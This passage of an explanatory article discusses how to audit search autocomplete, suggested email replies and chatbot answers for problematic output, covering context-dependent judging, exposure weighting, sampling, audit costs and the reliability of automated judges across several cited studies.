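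Even perfect judgements would not show how often searchers encounter problematic suggestions, because people type some prefixes far more often than others. If 80 of 1,000 pairs were problematic but all 80 had rare prefixes, users might see them in far fewer than 8% of searches. If one of the 80 instead had a very common prefix, it could reach more people than the other 79 together. To estimate exposure, researchers would have to weight each pair by how often the search engine shows it.

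## What does the study imply for audits of AI-generated suggestions and answers?

Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai tested only search suggestions, but they expect similar problems in other software that proposes text. With Hazen and other colleagues, they extend the discussion to search engines' "related searches", suggested replies in email and chat, and writing aids that complete or rewrite sentences. These systems also learn from past use and must handle a huge variety of situations with little information about them. In a Microsoft webinar, *Failures of imagination*, Olteanu and Su Lin Blodgett list the 2020 study as a resource on finding harms in language technologies, including those built on large language models.

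Neither source applies the experiments to a chatbot's answers, but doing so is a fairly safe inference because the argument about labelling doesn't depend on how a system produces its text. "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to "can I take this pill with food?" and a dangerous one to "can I take twice the dose?", so an annotator who saw only the answer couldn't label it. People ask for a chatbot's answers but not for search suggestions, so a chatbot is less likely to bring up a sensitive topic unprompted. More of the problems will presumably be answers that are wrong or hurtful given the question.

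### What an audit would need

An algorithm audit is a systematic test that feeds chosen inputs to a system and examines the outputs. Auditors following the study's approach would ask people to judge each output alongside the input that produced it. They would also show the same output with several inputs to see whether the judgements change.

Audits should also account for the likely intents behind a question. "How much paracetamol is too much" could come from a parent reading a label or from someone thinking of suicide. A chatbot often can't tell which, so auditors should ask whether its answer would be acceptable for both.

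Rare inputs need their own sample, because a random sample of traffic will consist mostly of common ones. Almost any long question to a chatbot is worded uniquely, so auditors would have to define rarity by topic.

For search, auditors also have to judge the whole list of suggestions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a search engine shows five suggestions, each with a 2% chance of being problematic. If those chances were independent, about 9.6% of lists (1 − 0.98⁵) would contain at least one problematic suggestion. Real suggestions are unlikely to be independent, since a prefix that produces one insulting suggestion probably produces more. The share of affected lists could be as low as 2%, if problematic suggestions always appeared five at a time, or as high as 10%, if no list contained more than one. An auditor can't work out that share from the rate for single suggestions alone.

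People look mostly at the top of a list, so a problematic suggestion's rank affects how many people read it. Suppose that 90% of users read the first suggestion, 70% the second, 50% the third, 30% the fourth and 10% the fifth (these figures are also invented). With the same 2% risk in each position, a user would read at least one problematic suggestion in about 4.9% of lists. A problematic suggestion in first place would reach nine times as many readers as one in fifth.

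A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, about 9.6% of people who asked five times would get at least one problematic answer. An audit that asks each question only once can't distinguish a question that always produces a problematic answer from one that rarely does.

Finally, auditors should keep every judgement and the judge's reasons for it, instead of reducing the judgements to a majority label. The first follow-up study shows why the reasons matter.

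### A test on email replies

In 2021 Robertson and colleagues, including Olteanu and Diaz, applied the approach to suggested email replies. They began with logs from Outlook, Microsoft's email program, which displays short replies in sets of three. Across 2.8 million sets, the displayed replies were shorter and more positive than the program's full stock, and the replies users clicked were shorter and more positive still. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read any emails, so they couldn't tell from the logs whether a cheerful reply suited the message.

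They then interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about suggested replies that had gone wrong or might. One worried that the program might suggest "that's great news" in response to a death. Others found suggested refusals too curt or some replies too familiar for work.

From the interviews, press reports and real suggestions, the researchers put together 132 pairs of email and reply. The pairs fell into seven categories, including impolite, confusing, gender-assuming and "dissonant", where the reply's emotion clashes with the email. About 84% of the replies came from a commercial email service, some with small edits. Each pair appeared with each of six senders (a coworker, supervisor, sibling, parent, friend or mentor), with and without a greeting and sign-off. Six crowd workers judged each version, giving 9,504 ratings from 259 workers.

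Judges found the dissonant replies the least appropriate, even worse than the impolite ones. "That's too bad" is a polite reply that fails only because the email says a doctor's visit went well. It is the email equivalent of a search suggestion that is problematic for the prefix, and a filter for rude phrases would miss it.

The sender mattered less. The widest gap was between a supervisor, to whom judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged, and a parent, at 39.6%. The gap was larger for unprofessional replies such as "Yup", which judges were 5% to 11% less likely to send unchanged to a supervisor, coworker or mentor than to a friend, parent or sibling. Adding a greeting and sign-off to the email lowered the share of replies judges would send unchanged by only 0.6%. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but with 4,752 ratings on each side, chance would often produce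 a difference of that size.

Judges generally gave good scores to replies that guessed someone's gender, such as "Let me know what he says" about an unnamed doctor. Yet more than 80 of their explanations for rewriting a reply showed concern about such guesses. If the researchers had kept only the scores, they would have concluded that these replies were mostly fine.

The experiment doesn't fully test the 2020 approach. It varied the sender of the email but didn't systematically pair the same reply with different emails, which would have isolated the effect of the email. Judges also saw one reply at a time, although Outlook shows three. Three cheerful replies to a difficult request might pressure someone to agree, even if each would be acceptable when shown alongside a refusal.

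### Later audits

Later audits have covered many more inputs but paid less attention to context. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, borrowed a method from research on search engines. They gave seven language models about 2,000 unfinished questions each, such as "why are" or "how should" followed by one of 171 social groups, and let the models continue. Automated classifiers then scored the completions for toxicity and for how positively they portrayed the group.

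When the prompts had the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat, six of the models produced between 0 and 12 toxic completions each, and the seventh, Falcon, produced 162. When the researchers removed the formatting so that the models worked more like autocomplete, the counts for the six rose to between 106 and 155. Falcon's developers hadn't trained it with such formatting, and its count fell to 90. An audit of the chat version alone would have misled readers about how the same models behave inside a search box.

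All seven models were small and released by March 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The audit's design also has limits that would remain if it were repeated on newer models. Every prompt names a social group, so the audit can't find stereotypes that appear when the prompt doesn't name one. Leidinger and Rogers collected only one completion per prompt, so there was no list of completions to judge. They varied the context of the outputs, but no person judged the outputs in that context or considered what a user might have wanted.

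Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, wanted to reach suggestions that a simple test would miss. They entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google, first alone and then followed by each letter from a to z. They fed each suggestion back in as a new query, to a depth of eight levels. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions. Software sorted these into politics, places and personal matters, and the researchers compared the mix for different groups of politicians.

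Women had a larger share of political suggestions than men. Earlier audits, which looked only at the first list of up to ten suggestions for each name, had found the opposite. The new result is weak, with a p-value of 0.045 among many comparisons. The earlier audits also differed in collecting suggestions over a long period and analysing only single words. Even so, the contradiction suggests that a finding about bias may depend on which inputs the auditors try.

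In this audit, Haak and Schaer didn't judge outputs in context either. They removed the politicians' names before sorting the suggestions, ignored rank, and measured topics without asking whether anyone would object. They also had no evidence for how much weight to give suggestions several levels down, which presumably far fewer users see.

In *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions* (2025), Ha, Kong and Jhaver collected YouTube's suggestions for queries about four racial groups. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects and maintains social power. The suggestions linked race to appearance, ability, culture, social equity and manner. Some repeated old prejudices, while others expressed minorities' resistance to them. An automated toxicity score might well fail to distinguish them, since a query about racism can contain the same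 words as a racist one.

Ha and colleagues therefore consider context more than the other two audits do, but mainly social and historical context. The judgements are the researchers' own, and this kind of reading doesn't test whether the same suggestion would seem acceptable to users who had typed something else or wanted something different.

### What users and practitioners want

None of these audits asked users what they wanted a company to do about the results. The 20 people Jhaver interviewed for the 2026 study had higher expectations of moderation on search engines than on social media, though their confidence in it was falling. They thought moderation had to balance the quality of information against access to diverse views. They wanted companies to update them on the review of any suggestion they reported and to explain the outcome. A company can give a useful explanation only if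 it has recorded why its judges objected, which is another reason to keep more than the final label.

The interviewees also often asked for personal controls, such as blocking, muting and word filters. These would help with disagreements over values, because people could hide what offends them without deciding for everyone else. But a word filter, like labelling without the prefix, ignores what the user has typed. Someone who mutes "gun" will also lose relevant suggestions when searching for a gun shop.

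Auditors face other difficulties. Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, including Olteanu, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). Representational harm occurs when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and classifiers for measuring it, but at most two of the practitioners used any given one.

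All 12 practitioners had rejected published tools because the tools didn't fit their own systems. One had to write new tests for work situations because the existing ones covered ordinary chat. Many doubted that the tools measured what they were supposed to. One practitioner examined a dataset for detecting gender bias and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using public test sets because the questions may have been in a model's training data, which would let it do well without being any safer.

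These findings suggest that a public list of bad suggestions would have limited use, even if people had labelled each one with its prefix in view. A published method that companies could apply to their own inputs would probably help more. Harvey and colleagues similarly recommend defining the harm precisely, building the tool from parts that others can change, and checking it again in every new setting.

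Some practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This could lead them to neglect suggestions that are problematic for a particular prefix, because blocking the query everywhere also removes it where it is useful. Others faced pressure from company routines. One organisation preferred a short set of tests, which the practitioner described as "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". A set that small can catch known problems if they return, but it can't cover many combinations of input and intent.

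The interviews don't show how common these difficulties are. The researchers emailed 73 strangers but interviewed only one of them, and found the other participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals. They think the group probably overrepresents people who had struggled with published tools.

### Cost, sampling and automated judges

Judging outputs in context is expensive, and no audit can cover every input. In the email study, Robertson and colleagues collected 72 ratings for each pair of email and reply, and paid about $15 an hour. If each rating took two minutes, which is a guess, each pair cost $36 in wages and the whole experiment about $4,750. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would cost $36,000, which a search company can easily afford. Judging one suggestion for each of 14 million common prefixes would cost about $500 million.

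Auditors can instead judge a sample and estimate the rate. If they find nothing problematic in 1,000 randomly chosen searches, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But a problem that occurs once in 10,000 searches has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in such a sample. Random sampling can support an estimate of how often people encounter problems, provided the sample reflects what users type and includes enough rare inputs to estimate the problem rate for those separately. It can't rule out rare but severe harms, such as a suggestion that points a suicidal person to a method, so auditors have to look for those deliberately.

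Hazen and colleagues describe one way to direct that search, called active learning. A classifier rates a large number of unlabelled queries, judges label the ones it rates with the least confidence, and the developers retrain it with those labels. This uses the judges' time well, but the classifier needs the prefix as input. If it is given only completed queries, it may rate "what does the bible say about abortion" as harmless with high confidence, and then no judge would review that query. The resulting labels also can't show how common problems are, because the method selects difficult cases.

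Another problem is that outside auditors rarely have access to search logs. They can collect suggestions by feeding queries back into the search engine, as Haak and Schaer did, but they can't see from this how many people type each prefix. They can show that a problem exists, but they need the company's data to estimate how many people it reaches.

Automated judges could cover far more inputs than people can, if they were accurate enough. Leidinger and Rogers detected models' refusals to complete prompts in two automated ways, by searching for typical opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a language classifier. The two methods agreed on only 77% of the responses. Mistral's measured refusal rate was 62% with the phrase search and 37% with the classifier. Recognising a refusal should be easier than deciding whether a suggestion is offensive in context, so auditors should compare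 an automated judge's decisions with people's before trusting it.

An automated judge could agree with people on most outputs while ignoring context, because most outputs may get the same label with or without it. A more demanding test would use matched pairs, in which the same output follows two different inputs and people object to it in only one case. A judge that ignores the input would give both the same label and get exactly half of them right, so a useful judge would need to score well above 50%. It should also predict how people's opinions divide, since a judge that has learned only the majority's view will repeat the majority's mistakes much faster than people could.

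Speed is less of an obstacle for audits than for live filters. The practitioners in Harvey and colleagues' study largely accepted the extra time and expense of using language models as judges when testing systems offline, but some ruled them out for live measurement because of delays or limits on the amount of text. An automated judge could become useful for auditing lists of suggestions long before it is fast enough to check each one as the user types.
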